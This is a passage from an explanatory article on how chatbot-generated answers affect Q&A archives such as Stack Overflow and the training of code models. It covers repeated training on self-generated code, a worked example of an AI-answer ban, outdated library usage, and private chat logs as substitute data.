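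One of the four, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, initially solved 37% of the problems on a standard programming test. After five rounds it solved 4% with no filter, 10% with the compilation check and 12% when it reviewed its own code. By then about 90% of the code that passed the compilation check could run, compared with 33% of unfiltered code and 32% of the code the model had approved. Self-review was no longer removing broken programs, although it still gave the best test result.

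A program that passes a compilation check is well formed but may not solve the problem. The models also trained on newly generated code in each round, without a stock of human code alongside it, so the results are probably worse than they would be for a company that kept its old data.

### Whether a ban keeps the data clean

How much a ban improves an archive depends on how well moderators enforce it and how often the models are wrong. Suppose users post 1,000 answers, 100 of them machine-generated, and a fifth of the human answers are wrong. Moderators delete 80 of the machine-generated answers and, by mistake, 9 human ones. The ban then cuts the share of machine-generated answers from 10% to 2.2%. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

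| Machine-generated answers that are wrong | Wrong answers in the archive without a ban | Wrong answers with a ban | Correct machine-generated answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 20.7% | 40 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 19.7% | 76 |
| 68% | 24.8% | 21.1% | about 26 |

The ban makes the archive more accurate if the model's error rate is like ChatGPT's in 2023 (top row), but slightly less accurate if the model is right 95% of the time. It makes the archive more accurate again in the bottom row, which uses the earlier example where people mostly post questions their own chatbot failed to answer. The numbers are invented, and the real error rate of human answers is unknown.

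Losing a correct machine-generated answer may not matter much if the next model could have written it. But that model could not have produced the evidence that somebody tested the answer. A chatbot's answer that ten knowledgeable people have tried and upvoted may be better training data than a human answer nobody has read, and a ban removes the chatbot's answer along with its votes.

Ma and colleagues found signs of such a loss on sites outside science and technology. After a ban, the share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 percentage points, from about 20%. The share did not clearly change on science and technology sites. Some of the missing answers may have been wrong, since askers sometimes accept wrong answers. Others may have arrived after eight hours because people took longer to write answers without AI.

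A disclosure rule like Server Fault's would preserve more information than a ban, because a developer could decide whether to train on the labelled answers. Under a ban, people who post chatbot answers anyway have a reason to hide it, so the answers that remain are unlabelled. But some users would ignore a disclosure rule too, so a developer who wants almost purely human text can use only posts from before ChatGPT, which don't cover newer software.

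### Questions that never reach the archive

Users now post far fewer answers than they did before ChatGPT, and filters cannot recover answers that nobody posted. The loss matters most for software that changes. A new version of a library may rename or remove a function, and a model that learned from older posts will keep suggesting the old one. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study in which models used outdated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites evidence that models are less accurate on recently released versions with little coverage in their training data.

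*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests models on 328 Python problems, each requiring a particular version of a library. Leading models solved only about half, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind*. Current models are probably better, but they can't have learned in training about software released afterwards.

Documentation can fill some of the gap, because an AI tool can look it up when somebody asks a question. In one experiment cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, this raised success rates by up to 13.5% on unfamiliar Rust functions. But a model may still generate code based on its training instead of the documentation. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reduced errors by having AI agents find the relevant documentation and then repeatedly check the code. Documentation describes how software should behave, though, and many people ask questions on Stack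 Overflow because their software behaved differently.

Public code shows how programmers use a library, but usually leaves out failed attempts and the reasons they failed. Computers can produce large numbers of test results, which record failures. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers used AI agents, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did. Companies that run these agents may therefore be able to collect many attempts and their test results.

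Models may also need fewer human examples than they used to. ITPro reported that researchers got GPT-5 to learn on its own Idris, a programming language with little available data. This kind of practice works best where a program can detect mistakes.

Private chats are the closest replacement for questions posted on Q&A sites. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's interactions with language models to become more valuable as AI text spread across the web. A chat log contains the question, the model's attempts and the user's complaints, which are much like the comments under a public answer. But the log may not show whether an answer helped, because satisfied users and those who have given up may both close the window without saying so. The logs also stay with the company that runs the chatbot, while anyone could learn from Stack Overflow's public pages.

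Most importantly, nobody else corrects the answer in a private chat. On the public page, a specialist noticed weeks later that the code dropped some customers' orders. In a private chat, the asker would probably have run the code, seen it work on her data and thanked the chatbot, and the log would look like a success.
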